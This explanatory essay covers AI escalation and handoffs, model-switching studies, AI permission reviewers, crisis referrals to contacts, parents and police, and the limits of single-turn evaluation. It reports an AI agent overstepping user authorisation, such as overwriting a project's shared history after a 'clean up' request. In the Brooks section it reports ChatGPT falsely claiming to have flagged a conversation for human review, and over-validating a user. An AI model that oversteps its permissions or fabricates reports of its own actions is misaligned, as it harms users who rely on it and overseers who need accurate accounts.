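Ganz and colleagues tested whether a stronger model should receive everything the weaker one has done, using 500 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, where automated tests decide whether a fix works. They paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. The weaker model started each task, and the stronger one took over at one of seven points. The earliest was the step by which the weaker model, working alone, had finished 5% of tasks of similar difficulty, and the latest was the step by which it had finished half of them.

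The stronger model always received the files as the weaker model had left them. In some runs it also got the full history of reasoning, commands and results, and in others a summary written by one of the two models, or nothing more. The researchers measured how much of the difference in quality each handoff recovered:

gap recovered = (handoff − weaker model) / (stronger model − weaker model)

where each term is the share of tasks solved. On the tasks still unfinished at the switch, Haiku alone solved 60.7% and Opus alone 79.2%. With the full history, Opus solved 69.2% after taking over, which is a little under half of the gap.

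| How the system handled the task | Gap recovered, Claude | Cost per task, Claude | Gap recovered, GPT | Cost per task, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model throughout | 0% | $0.40 | 0% | $0.06 |
| Stronger model throughout | 100% | $0.72 | 100% | $0.47 |
| Handoff with full history | 47% | $1.61 | 36% | $0.36 |
| Handoff with weaker model's summary | 60% | $0.75 | 40% | $0.27 |
| Handoff with stronger model's summary | 49% | $0.98 | 40% | $0.43 |
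| Handoff with the files only | 64% | $0.81 | 84% | $0.50 |
| Stronger model starts again from scratch | 100% | $0.90 | 100% | $0.51 |

For the Claude models, handing over the full history was the worst of these choices. It cost more than twice as much as using Opus from the start and solved fewer tasks. Even discarding Haiku's work and starting again with Opus was cheaper and better.

The step counts help explain why. Haiku took about 47 steps on average before the switch, and Opus then took about 27 more, compared with 31 when it worked alone. Haiku's work therefore saved Opus about four steps. Each of Opus's steps after the switch also cost 2.2 times as much as when it started from Haiku's summary, because it had to process the long history every time.

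The GPT models show a different problem. Sol took about seven more steps when it had Luna's history and about 15 when it had only the files, and it solved far more tasks with only the files. The history may have led Sol to accept Luna's partial answer too soon. Telling the stronger model that a different model had done the earlier work doesn't solve the problem. In a test run only with Claude, it raised the share of the gap recovered from 48% to 55%.

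Dropping the history improved results for both pairs by more than chance would explain, but it is less certain that this saves money. In a second comparison, on nearly the same tasks, the files-only handoff from Haiku to Opus cost $0.94 instead of $0.81, slightly more than starting again.

The experiment switched models at fixed points, including on tasks the weaker model would have solved. In practice, a router would try to escalate the tasks on which the weaker model was struggling, so it might do better if it identified them well. In the experiment, later handoffs recovered less. With the full history, the share recovered fell from 57% for early switches to 39% for late ones with Claude, and from 44% to 30% with GPT.

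A hotel usually can't restart a conversation, because the guest has already explained the problem and the assistant may have issued a refund. The closest equivalent to passing on only the files would be to give the supervisory agent the guest's messages, the booking record and a list of actions taken, without the assistant's reasoning. Nobody has tested that in this setting. Ganz and colleagues' other results suggest that the penalty may be smaller in a chat. In 535 tasks where users revealed what they wanted over several messages, Claude handoffs with the full history recovered 86% of the gap and cost less than using Opus throughout. The test favours escalation, though, because the last requirement always arrived after the switch. On web research questions, GPT handoffs recovered 96% of the gap but cost more than starting again.

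History is useful when the handoff goes the other way, from a stronger model to a cheaper one. Giving the cheaper model the full history preserves 50% of the gap between the two models for Claude and 79% for GPT, compared with 28% and 53% when it gets only the files. For Claude, the full-history handoff costs $0.51 per task, compared with $0.85 for using Opus throughout. A company could therefore have its best model diagnose a problem and a cheaper one carry out the remaining steps.

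### When to switch

In *Handoff Curves*, Matos, Liu and Zhang (2026) examined whether a router gains anything by waiting before it switches models. Their curve shows the chance of success and the average cost for a given task when one model takes the first k steps and another takes the rest. They measured these curves directly in 34,204 runs with three Qwen models of about 8, 35 and 397 billion parameters. The tasks involved using software tools over several turns (the BFCL benchmark), tracking what a person wants in a dialogue (MultiWOZ), and serving simulated shoppers (τ-retail).

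They then compared two policies that used the same trained router. One chose a model at the start and kept it. The other made the same first choice but, if that was to stay with the starting model, could still switch later, to a larger or smaller model. They scored both by

success − λ × (cost / typical cost)

with larger values of λ giving cost more weight.

When the middle-sized model started the task, the option to switch models later brought no clear improvement on BFCL or MultiWOZ at any of the 15 weights. At the lower weights on BFCL, it added about a tenth of a cent to a task that typically cost less than half a cent, without clearly improving success.

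The main reason is that the router was poor at recognising which tasks would benefit from switching. After the first step, the correlation between predicted and actual gains from switching was about 0.07. At one weight on BFCL, the router switched to the smallest model 98 times because it predicted a higher success rate. Those runs succeeded 44.4% of the time, while staying with the current model would have succeeded 77.0% of the time. The switched runs also cost slightly more. Providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, but a new model has to read the conversation at full price, so moving to a cheaper model can raise the bill.

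A later switch looked most useful when the starting model was a poor choice. When the router started with the smallest model on BFCL, switching later raised the success rate by 4.7 points at one weight, for almost no extra cost. Matos and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test in a new experiment. On the 47 tasks where the router switched, it succeeded 32.1% of the time. Switching at the start would have succeeded 72.1% of the time for about a twentieth of a cent more, so the late switch only partly made up for the poor first choice.

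The weights matter for customer service. The example with 98 switches uses a λ of 0.2, which values a solved task at only about two cents. For a hotel that loses $60 when its assistant is wrong, the results that ignore cost are more relevant. In those results, allowing later switches changed success by −0.7 points on BFCL and +1.1 on MultiWOZ, both small enough to be chance. The hotel should probably start with the stronger model rather than wait for the cheaper one to struggle. Cascades are better suited to high-volume work in which mistakes cost very little.

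Timing may still matter. A router that can barely predict the benefit of switching will seldom choose the right moment, but a better router might do so more often. The tests most like customer service are also the smallest, with only 17 τ-retail tasks for the middle-sized model. Allowing later switches there raised success by 10 points with one router, but the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no real gain.

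### How AI reviewers compare with people

An AI reviewer can block dangerous actions more reliably than a person asked to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or refused the agent's requests. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the AI reviewer blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

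The AI blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused only six that the AI allowed. These figures and the totals imply that the AI and the testers made the same decision in 247 cases, or 23%. The AI was right in almost all of their disagreements. Requiring both to approve a command would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers knew they were in a study and had no projects of their own at risk, so careful professionals might do much better. But actual Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, although most are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that people pay more attention when they have fewer and more meaningful decisions.

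Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This is weaker evidence because users weren't assigned to a mode at random, and a model graded the harm.

OpenAI reports a very different figure for agreement, with its reviewer approving 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. But a reviewer that approved everything would score 100% on that measure. The refusals by OpenAI's reviewer are more informative, though the evidence on them comes from artificial cases. It refused 90.3% of those in which an agent went too far in trying to complete its task.

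### What a second model can't supply

A supervisory agent can apply a rule about who may authorise an action, but it can't give consent on the user's behalf. In March 2026, Anthropic tested its reviewer on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. One user had asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, which didn't authorise it to overwrite the project's shared history. Similarly, a guest who writes "just sort it out" hasn't agreed to cancel the booking. A more capable model may interpret such phrases better, but somebody still has to ask the guest when the meaning is unclear.

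A coordinator can make this harder because the specialist agent receives delegated instructions as though they came from the user. If the hotel's coordinator tells the billing agent to refund €360, the billing agent may have no way of knowing that the guest asked for €180. Claude Code therefore checks a task when the main agent delegates it, while the task can still be compared with the user's request, and reviews the specialist's actions before the results come back.

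A second model also cannot supply a fact that no system has recorded. If a receptionist promised a guest a refund in person, a stronger model reading the same booking record will not find the promise there either, so the assistant has to ask the front desk.

People also remain responsible for a supervisory agent's decisions. A company can write the agent's policy and a user can override some of its refusals, but a guest or regulator can't hold the agent accountable for a bad decision. Claude Code's reviewer never approves some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Claude Code turns to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, but if it is running without a user, it ends the process. A hotel that relies on a supervisory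 agent overnight still needs a plan for cases the agent can't settle.

Finally, two models may make the same mistake. If the hotel's help page gives last year's tourist tax, both will probably quote it. Matos and colleagues note that the gains from choosing among models depend on the failures those models share. Neither handoff study measures how often the stronger model repeats the weaker one's error, but the hotel's costs show how much that rate matters.

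The assistant has a 15% chance of being wrong about the second payment. Suppose the supervisory agent costs ten cents, repeats a share r of the assistant's mistakes and adds none of its own. With errors at $60, its expected cost is

$0.10 + r × 0.15 × $60

An operator who is wrong 3% of the time costs $7.80 on the same basis, so the supervisory agent is cheaper unless it repeats more than about 86% of the assistant's mistakes. If an error costs $600, as with a stolen card, the operator's expected cost rises to $24, and the supervisory agent is cheaper only if it repeats less than about 27% of the mistakes. The hotel could estimate r by giving the supervisory agent a few hundred conversations in which the assistant is known to have erred and measuring the share of errors it misses. The test should also include correct answers, because otherwise an agent that objected to everything would get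 a perfect score.

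## Escalation when a user may be in danger

Someone who tells a general-purpose chatbot that they want to die or hurt somebody usually hasn't asked for a person and may not want one, unlike a hotel guest who asks for a person to look at a double charge. The person best placed to help may also be outside the company that runs the chatbot, such as a friend, a parent or a police officer. To reach them, the company has to act on a conversation that the user probably thought was private.

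OpenAI's investigators at first searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. By August 2025 the company handled suicidal intent and threats to others separately, as OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes. ChatGPT gave users who expressed suicidal intent a helpline number, such as 988 in the United States. If a user seemed to be planning to harm others, a small team trained on the company's rules reviewed the conversation and could ban the account.

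Giving a user a helpline number is only a referral. A company escalates when it contacts the police itself and gives them information about the user, though companies also call this "referring" someone to the police.

### Trusted Contact

In May 2026 OpenAI began letting adult ChatGPT users name someone for OpenAI to alert if the user showed signs of self-harm (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). The user nominates one other adult, such as a friend or relative, in ChatGPT's settings. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. If they decline, the user can nominate someone else.

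From then on, automated monitoring looks for conversations in which the user may be discussing self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern. When it finds one, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to get in touch with them first. A small team of specially trained people then reviews the case. OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, ChatGPT sends the contact a short email, text message or in-app notification.

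The notification gives only the general reason, that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way. It asks the contact to check in with the user and links to expert advice on how to have that conversation. To protect the user's privacy, it includes no transcript or details of the chat.

This process has two handoffs. The reviewer receives the conversation and a decision to make, much like the person who approves a refund. The friend then receives a responsibility with almost no context. Unlike a hotel operator who gets a vague note, the friend can't read the transcript, so they may struggle to judge whether to phone in the morning or drive over immediately. Sharing so little with the friend might make people willing to switch the feature on.

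ChatGPT warns the user before anyone has reviewed the conversation. This gives the user a chance to call their contact first, which may be the best outcome. But a novelist whose draft triggers the monitoring will get the same warning, even if a reviewer dismisses the case a few minutes later. Users can also remove their contact at any time, but it is unclear from OpenAI's announcement whether doing so after the warning stops a review already under way.

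The opt-in probably limits the feature more than the accuracy of the monitoring does. Suppose one in ten users at serious risk has an active contact, the monitoring detects 80% of those cases, reviewers confirm 80% of the ones they see, and half of the contacts read the message in time. A contact then learns of the danger in time in

0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 3.2%

of all serious cases. With these invented numbers, perfect detection would raise the share only to 4%, while doubling the number of users with a contact would raise it to 6.4%.

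### Alerts to parents

Trusted Contact extends an earlier system for teenagers. Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to their child's, but they can't read the child's conversations. If the monitoring and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may send the parents an alert with only the information they need to keep the child safe.

OpenAI has since added reasons for an alert. In July 2026, it began telling parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*. In August, it added notifications about eating disorders as part of a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically puts users into this version if they give an age in that range or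 its system estimates that they are under 18.

In an outside test, the alerts often didn't arrive. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. No parent account received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The institute infers that alerts depend on an account's history, not on how serious a message is.

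That design would be dangerous for a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time, and parents couldn't know about the delay. But the test can't show where the alerts stopped. The monitoring may have ignored the new accounts, or it may have flagged them and a reviewer may have concluded that a new account containing only alarming messages belonged to a tester. The second explanation would be less worrying, though a real teenager can also have a new account.

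Conversation history is useful because, as OpenAI points out, some risks become clear only over a long conversation or several separate ones. OpenAI now gives ChatGPT short safety summaries of earlier chats. It reports that with this context, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe-response performance improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. Those figures measure ChatGPT's replies, so a parent can't use them to judge whether more of the right cases reached a reviewer.

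The institute also found that ChatGPT left out more than one in four of the crisis referrals it should have given in the institute's mental health tests. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version during many days of testing, even when testers said they were 13. A teenager who signs up with a false birth date and no linked parent therefore has neither protection.

### Reports to the police

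OpenAI's published standard for contacting the police is "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the steps that can lead to a police referral. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it in context, including relevant behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find that it breaks the rules, or pass it on for more detailed review. A few cases that suggest serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, where the risk is rated against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult cases.

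The criteria are flexible because a user planning violence may never mention a target, a method and a time in the same chat. The flexibility makes sense, but it makes the standard hard for an outsider to apply. Two careful reviewers could read the same conversation and disagree about whether the risk is imminent.

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 reports to law enforcement in the third quarter and that they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI did not give the number of users or conversations involved, the countries, the number of arrests or a figure for any earlier quarter.

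Without a denominator, 200 reports could be far too many or far too few. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, which makes about one report for every five million, but that rate is of little use. It would help more to know how many conversations the monitoring flagged, how many of those the reviewers investigated, and how often the police found a real threat. The number of dangerous users OpenAI saw and didn't report is the hardest to get.

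OpenAI does publish counts for some other kinds of case. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, as well as 28 emergency requests from governments for user data. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but according to Rijo it hasn't committed to including the number of police reports by country or of banned accounts.

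OpenAI supported its claim about disrupted plots by linking to two news stories. One is about a farmer in Brazil accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

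If he was in custody continuously until then, his arrest came around 20 June, so OpenAI must have reported him in the second quarter and he probably isn't one of the 200. His lawyer also argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed and not ChatGPT's replies. Without the replies, police may be unable to tell whether a message is a plan, a fantasy or an answer to a leading question. Trusted Contact leaves out the conversation to protect the user, but a user facing prosecution may need all of it to be disclosed.

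Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has also contacted the police. Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) describes two cases from press reports. In one, a user told Claude on a Friday afternoon in August 2026 that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man later said he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him.

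About six weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office, and the next night she said she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages, a human team read them, and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her, and she faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

Brinsa criticizes Anthropic's policies for describing what the company may do without revealing who decides, how quickly, or at what threshold, but doesn't argue that it should have kept quiet. Speed clearly varies, and in the first case more than three and a half days, including a weekend, passed between the message and police involvement. Press reports don't show how much of that time passed before a person saw the message.

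### The Brooks case

All of these routes depend on monitoring that runs separately from the chatbot. The model that writes the replies may have no information about this monitoring, yet ChatGPT described it in detail to Allan Brooks.

Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, talked with ChatGPT for about three weeks in May 2025, in a conversation of more than a million words. ChatGPT convinced him that he had made a mathematical discovery and that the fate of the world depended on him. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he stopped believing this with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. He then told ChatGPT that somebody had to let OpenAI know what had happened.

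The transcripts of what followed appear in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), whose author used to work on safety at OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When Brooks asked whether this was true, it answered that his distress had triggered an automatic flag and that it had also raised one manually. A few hours later he asked for an update, and ChatGPT wrote that there were now several critical flags and that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

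ChatGPT had made all of this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that the chatbot could not trigger a human review and could not see whether any automatic flag existed. Its replies were convincing enough that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, wondered whether the company had added the feature.

Brooks was sceptical and wrote to OpenAI's support team himself. After an automated screening message, he received advice on changing the name ChatGPT used for him and managing what it remembered. He objected and asked for someone in the safety or legal team, but the next reply explained in general terms why chatbots make mistakes. He then sent files of excerpts, but again nobody engaged with the details, and his case never seems to have reached anyone who could act on it.

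OpenAI already had safety tools that could detect the problem, and they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages when Adler examined the conversation. Adler told Nolan that the tools could detect that ChatGPT was over-validating Brooks, but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI had not connected these tools, the chatbot that announced escalations and the support team to one another.

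OpenAI told Nolan that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Newer models may well make fewer such claims, but a language model can still easily write "I've passed this to our team" when the software has done nothing. Brooks had a reason to check, but someone who believes the sentence may wait for help, which could leave them worse off than if the model had honestly said "I can't contact anyone".

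A false claim like this can also make a test give the wrong result. The *SCOPE* program for checking customer-service conversations counts a statement that a person will be in touch as evidence of escalation. A similar check that reads only the transcript could have marked the Brooks conversation as correctly escalated.

The reverse also happens, as monitoring can send a conversation to a reviewer without the chatbot mentioning it. A company therefore needs to record both what the assistant told the user and whether a case arrived in somebody's queue. Adler recommends giving the chatbot an up-to-date list of its features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. A stricter safeguard would be to have ordinary code tell the user that the conversation has been escalated, and only after the receiving system has returned a case number.

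### Missed cases and false alarms

The best-known missed escalation preceded a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. OpenAI banned a user's account in June 2025 but did not tell the police. The user opened another account and later carried out the shooting, as 512 Pixels' *Sam Altman Apologizes to British Columbia Community* recounts. In April 2026 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized to the town, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

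Banning the account protected OpenAI's service but alerted nobody to the danger. The same limitation applies to a safeguard OpenAI announced in October 2026, which lets ChatGPT end a chat if the user seems fixated on hurting someone. Unless a person also reviews the case, ending the chat may just leave the company unable to monitor it.

This account would have been harder to pick out beforehand, even though calling the police looks obviously right in hindsight, because people planning an attack are extremely rare among a chatbot's users. Suppose 1,000 of a billion weekly users are seriously planning violence. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others would flag 900 real cases and about 100,000 false ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, would be below 1%.

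Human review greatly reduces false alarms but doesn't eliminate them. If reviewers start with 900 real cases and 100,000 false ones, then keep 90% of the real cases and dismiss 99% of the false ones, they will have 810 real cases and 1,000 false ones left. Reporting everyone left would send the police to more harmless people than dangerous ones.

How much a false alarm matters depends on who receives it. The break-even rule for the hotel can be adapted. Let q be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm if nobody acts, s the share of that harm the receiver would prevent on average, and F the burden that contacting them puts on the user and everyone else. Contacting them is worthwhile when

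q > F / (s × H)

If H is 1,000, s is 0.5 and showing a helpline number has a burden of 1, ChatGPT should show the number whenever the probability is above 0.2%. If a message to a friend has a burden of 25, its threshold is 5%, and if a police visit has a burden of 200, its threshold is 40%. Nobody knows the real values, and some people would object to weighing a life against embarrassment at all. But the order of the thresholds seems right, and it supports having several receivers with different thresholds, as OpenAI does.

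A police visit can do much worse than embarrass the user. Nolan describes the death of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with severe mental illness who became delusional while using ChatGPT. In April 2025, his father called the police after an altercation, hoping they would take Taylor for a psychiatric evaluation. Taylor reportedly charged at the officers with a knife, and they shot and killed him. OpenAI hadn't called the police, but the case strongly supports trying a friend or a clinician first when the main danger is to the user.

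### The people who read the chats

Every escalation to a friend, a parent or the police goes through human reviewers, who are few compared with the number of users. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. That was about 1.2 million people, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). If a reviewer spent five minutes on each person, the work would take 100,000 hours a week, or 2,500 full-time staff.

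Trusted Contact needs far fewer reviewers because it covers only people who have signed up. If one in a hundred of those 1.2 million had a contact, reviewers would see 12,000 cases a week, or about 71 an hour. With six reviewers on duty at all hours, the team could just keep up. If the number of cases then doubled one evening, about 70 would be waiting after an hour. The next user's case would take another hour to reach a reviewer, so the team would already be missing its one-hour target. As at the hotel, a detector that flags more cases can make things worse if nobody hires more reviewers.

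The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to review. One woman who did this work felt as if she were reading people's diaries for a living. Reviewers who spend their days on such material may also become slower or less sensitive to it, much as Claude Code's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as they saw more requests.

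The diary comparison raises privacy concerns for users. When OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might report threats to the police, many people reacted angrily, as Al-Sibai describes in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. OpenAI has since set out a plan to encrypt conversations so that even the company couldn't read them. Automated systems would look for danger, and only serious misuse and critical risks would reach "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers".

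People also read chats for reasons other than safety review. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, based on leaked documents, that workers read users' prompts, some of them sensitive and personal, to help improve OpenAI's models. Users who learn this may not distinguish between the two kinds of reader, so reading chats for product development could make them warier of the safety review meant to protect them.

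Safety and privacy don't always conflict. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* questions whether more of one must mean less of the other. Trusted Contact is a fair example of protecting both, since users choose the contact in advance and the contact never sees the chat. Police reports are harder to reconcile with privacy, because a person planning an attack won't agree to be reported.

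If people in danger stop confiding in a chatbot because they fear being reported, monitoring can't detect the danger and the chatbot won't know to give them a helpline number. Anger online is poor evidence of how often this happens. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 800 million in October 2025 to more than a billion by September 2026, so reporting didn't drive people away in large numbers, but they may be more careful about what they type. OpenAI could check whether users who receive a Trusted Contact warning keep talking about how they feel, call their friend, or never mention the subject again. The last group would be the hardest to interpret, because OpenAI couldn't tell from its own records whether they had found help elsewhere or were only avoiding the subject with the chatbot.

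## What a single-turn score leaves out

A single-turn test leaves out everything after the reply by design, and usually everything before the last message too. This hardly matters for a guest's question about breakfast times, because the answer is already right or wrong when the guest reads it. But the value of a reply that escalates depends almost entirely on what happens next, and a company often can't see what a user does after a crisis warning.

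### The argument

Call the assistant's input x and its reply y. A single-turn score is a function of these two things and nothing else:

score = g(x, y)

The value of escalating depends on more than that:

value = V(h, x, y, z)

Here h is what happened earlier in the conversation and z is what happens afterwards. If two conversations have the same x and y but different values, g gives them the same score, so it is wrong about at least one.

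Suppose a hotel guest writes "It's still not fixed" and the assistant replies "I'm connecting you with our payments team." In one conversation, this happens at 11 a.m. after two failed attempts, and an operator reverses the duplicate charge within five minutes. In another, it happens at midnight after eight failed attempts, when nobody is on duty. Both turns would get the same score, even under a more careful rubric, because the message and the reply are identical.

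A single-turn score leaves out the earlier turns, which show how late the handoff comes and how frustrated the guest already is. On Taobao, handoffs triggered by frustration tended to come late and were associated with much lower ratings. The score also leaves out what happens afterwards. The guest may wait thirty seconds or give up after ten minutes. The handoff note may reach the operator intact, or with €15 where it should have €180. The operator may or may not solve the problem, and everyone further back in the queue waits longer because of this case. The transfer may not happen at all, as when ChatGPT told Allan Brooks about an escalation that never took place.

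A tester can include the earlier turns by putting the whole transcript into the input x and grading only the next reply. This helps, but the earlier replies come from the assistant in the original conversation, and a new assistant might never have reached that point. The score also still leaves out what happens after the graded reply.

Another fix is to score each escalation at the average success rate of past ones, say 0.85 of a solved case. But somebody has to follow escalated cases to the end to get that figure, and it will change if the assistant starts escalating more, because the queue will grow.

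### A thousand conversations

Suppose two assistants receive the same 1,000 conversations. Assistant A answers all of them and gets 820 right. Assistant B escalates 300 and answers the other 700, getting 630 right. If only correct answers count, A scores 82% and B scores 63%.

If operators solve 85% of the escalated cases, or 255, B's system solves 885 problems, 65 more than A. But if 40% of the escalated users leave the queue before reaching an operator, operators see only 180 of them and solve 153. B's system then solves 783, and A is ahead again, although neither assistant's replies have changed.

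| What the measure counts | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of all conversations | 82% | 63% |
| Correct answers, out of those the assistant answered | 82% | 90% |
| Correct answers, with every escalation counted as correct | 82% | 93% |
| Problems solved if everyone waits for an operator | 820 | 885 |
| Problems solved if 40% leave the queue | 820 | 783 |

In the first three rows, either assistant can score higher, depending on how the scorer treats escalations. None of those three scores changes when users start leaving the queue.

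If a is the share of users who leave and s is the share of the remaining cases that operators solve, B's system solves

630 + 300 × (1 − a) × s

This exceeds 820 when (1 − a) × s is above 0.633. If operators solve 85% of the cases they handle, B is better as long as no more than about a quarter of users leave.

The number who leave probably depends on how many cases B escalates. Suppose the operators can take only 180 cases before people give up. B could then escalate 180 and answer the other 120 itself. If A and B give the same answers to the 700 conversations that B originally kept, A must be right in 190 of the remaining 300, or 63%. At that rate B would get 76 of the 120 right, and its system would solve 630 + 76 + 153 = 859 problems. That is more than A solves, and more than B solved by escalating all 300 with the same operators. The best number of escalations therefore depends on staffing,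 which can't be judged from the replies alone.

Counting solved problems still treats all failures alike. Some of A's 180 failures involve guests who believe a wrong answer, while most of B's failures in the last row involve people who know nobody has helped them. When a card has been stolen, believing a wrong answer is probably worse than knowing you haven't been helped.

### Deciding whether a handoff was due

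Even a grader who ignores the outcome and judges only whether the assistant should have escalated needs to see more than the last reply. For example, the policy in the customer-support test that Mazza and Levi built for *SCOPE* calls for a handoff once the user has raised the same unresolved request at least three times. Rephrasing the request or complaining that the last suggestion didn't work counts as raising it again, but asking a new question or giving information that changes the situation doesn't.

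The program sends a language model two questions. The first, "p_warranted", is whether the user reached three repeats, and the model gets the whole conversation to answer it. The second, "p_escalated", is whether the assistant's final reply connects the user with a person, and the model gets only that reply. Ordinary code then compares the answers, and the assistant acted correctly if they match.

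The 286 test conversations show how little the final reply settles:

| | Assistant escalated | Assistant did not escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff due | 74 (correct) | 69 (wrong) |
| Handoff not due | 70 (wrong) | 73 (correct) |

Suppose a grader knows only whether the final reply escalated. Escalating was correct in 74 of 144 cases, and not escalating was correct in 73 of 142. The grader's best guess is therefore always "correct", which is right for 147 of the 286 replies, or 51%, little better than chance. The wording of a reply might provide a few extra clues, such as an apology for repeated trouble.

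Mazza and Levi chose a nearly even mix of cases, which makes this failure easy to see. Few conversations in real traffic need a handoff, so the failure can go unnoticed there, as can a router that never hands over.

Even with the transcript, accuracy depends on how the grader uses it. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, was right only 56% of the time when it received the whole conversation and the policy in one prompt. The divided program reached 82% with the same model and 95% with the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash.

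Even a score of 95% measures agreement with the policy rather than benefit to the customer. In one example, a customer asks for a refund on a blender that hasn't arrived. The tracking page then shows that someone signed for it, and the customer asks for the refund twice more. The policy doesn't require a handoff, because the news about the signature changed the situation and that message doesn't count as a repeat. But a customer disputing a signature may well need a person, in which case a grader who applies the policy correctly will approve the wrong decision.

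### Accuracy falls as the conversation goes on

Even when the assistant keeps a case, a single-turn score may overstate its chance of being right by the fifth message. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split tasks that models usually see in one message into fragments. One task asks how long a boy will take to get ready for a snowball fight, given how fast he makes snowballs, how fast they melt and how many he needs. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long until he is ready, then supplies the other facts one at a time.

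Across 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance fell by an average of 39% relative to the single-turn score. Models that received the fragments all at once as a list kept 95% of their single-turn performance, so the fragmentation itself accounts for little of the drop.

Laban and Hayashi ran each task ten times to find out whether the models had lost ability or consistency. They measured ability by the 90th percentile of a model's scores on the same task, and inconsistency by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Ability fell by 16%, while inconsistency more than doubled. Models tended to guess missing details, answer too early and then rely on their own wrong answers. An assistant that can solve a guest's problem may therefore still fail to solve it in a particular conversation.

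Newer models still have this problem. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 414 tasks. The models averaged 91.7% when one message contained the whole task and 55.4% when the information came over several turns.

Programming was the main exception. GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96% to 93% on code, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 98% to 95%. But GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 94% to 43% on database queries and from 87% to 41% on choosing the right software calls. Support assistants spend much of their time looking up records and calling tools, so their work may be more like the tasks where the decline persists.

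Small detours lowered the average, to 51.0% when the simulated user asked two clarifying questions that changed nothing and to 47.4% when the user proposed a change and then rejected it. In the second case, about 60% of the new errors contained the rejected idea. For example, a hotel guest might ask whether a voucher would be quicker than a refund, decide against the voucher, and still receive one.

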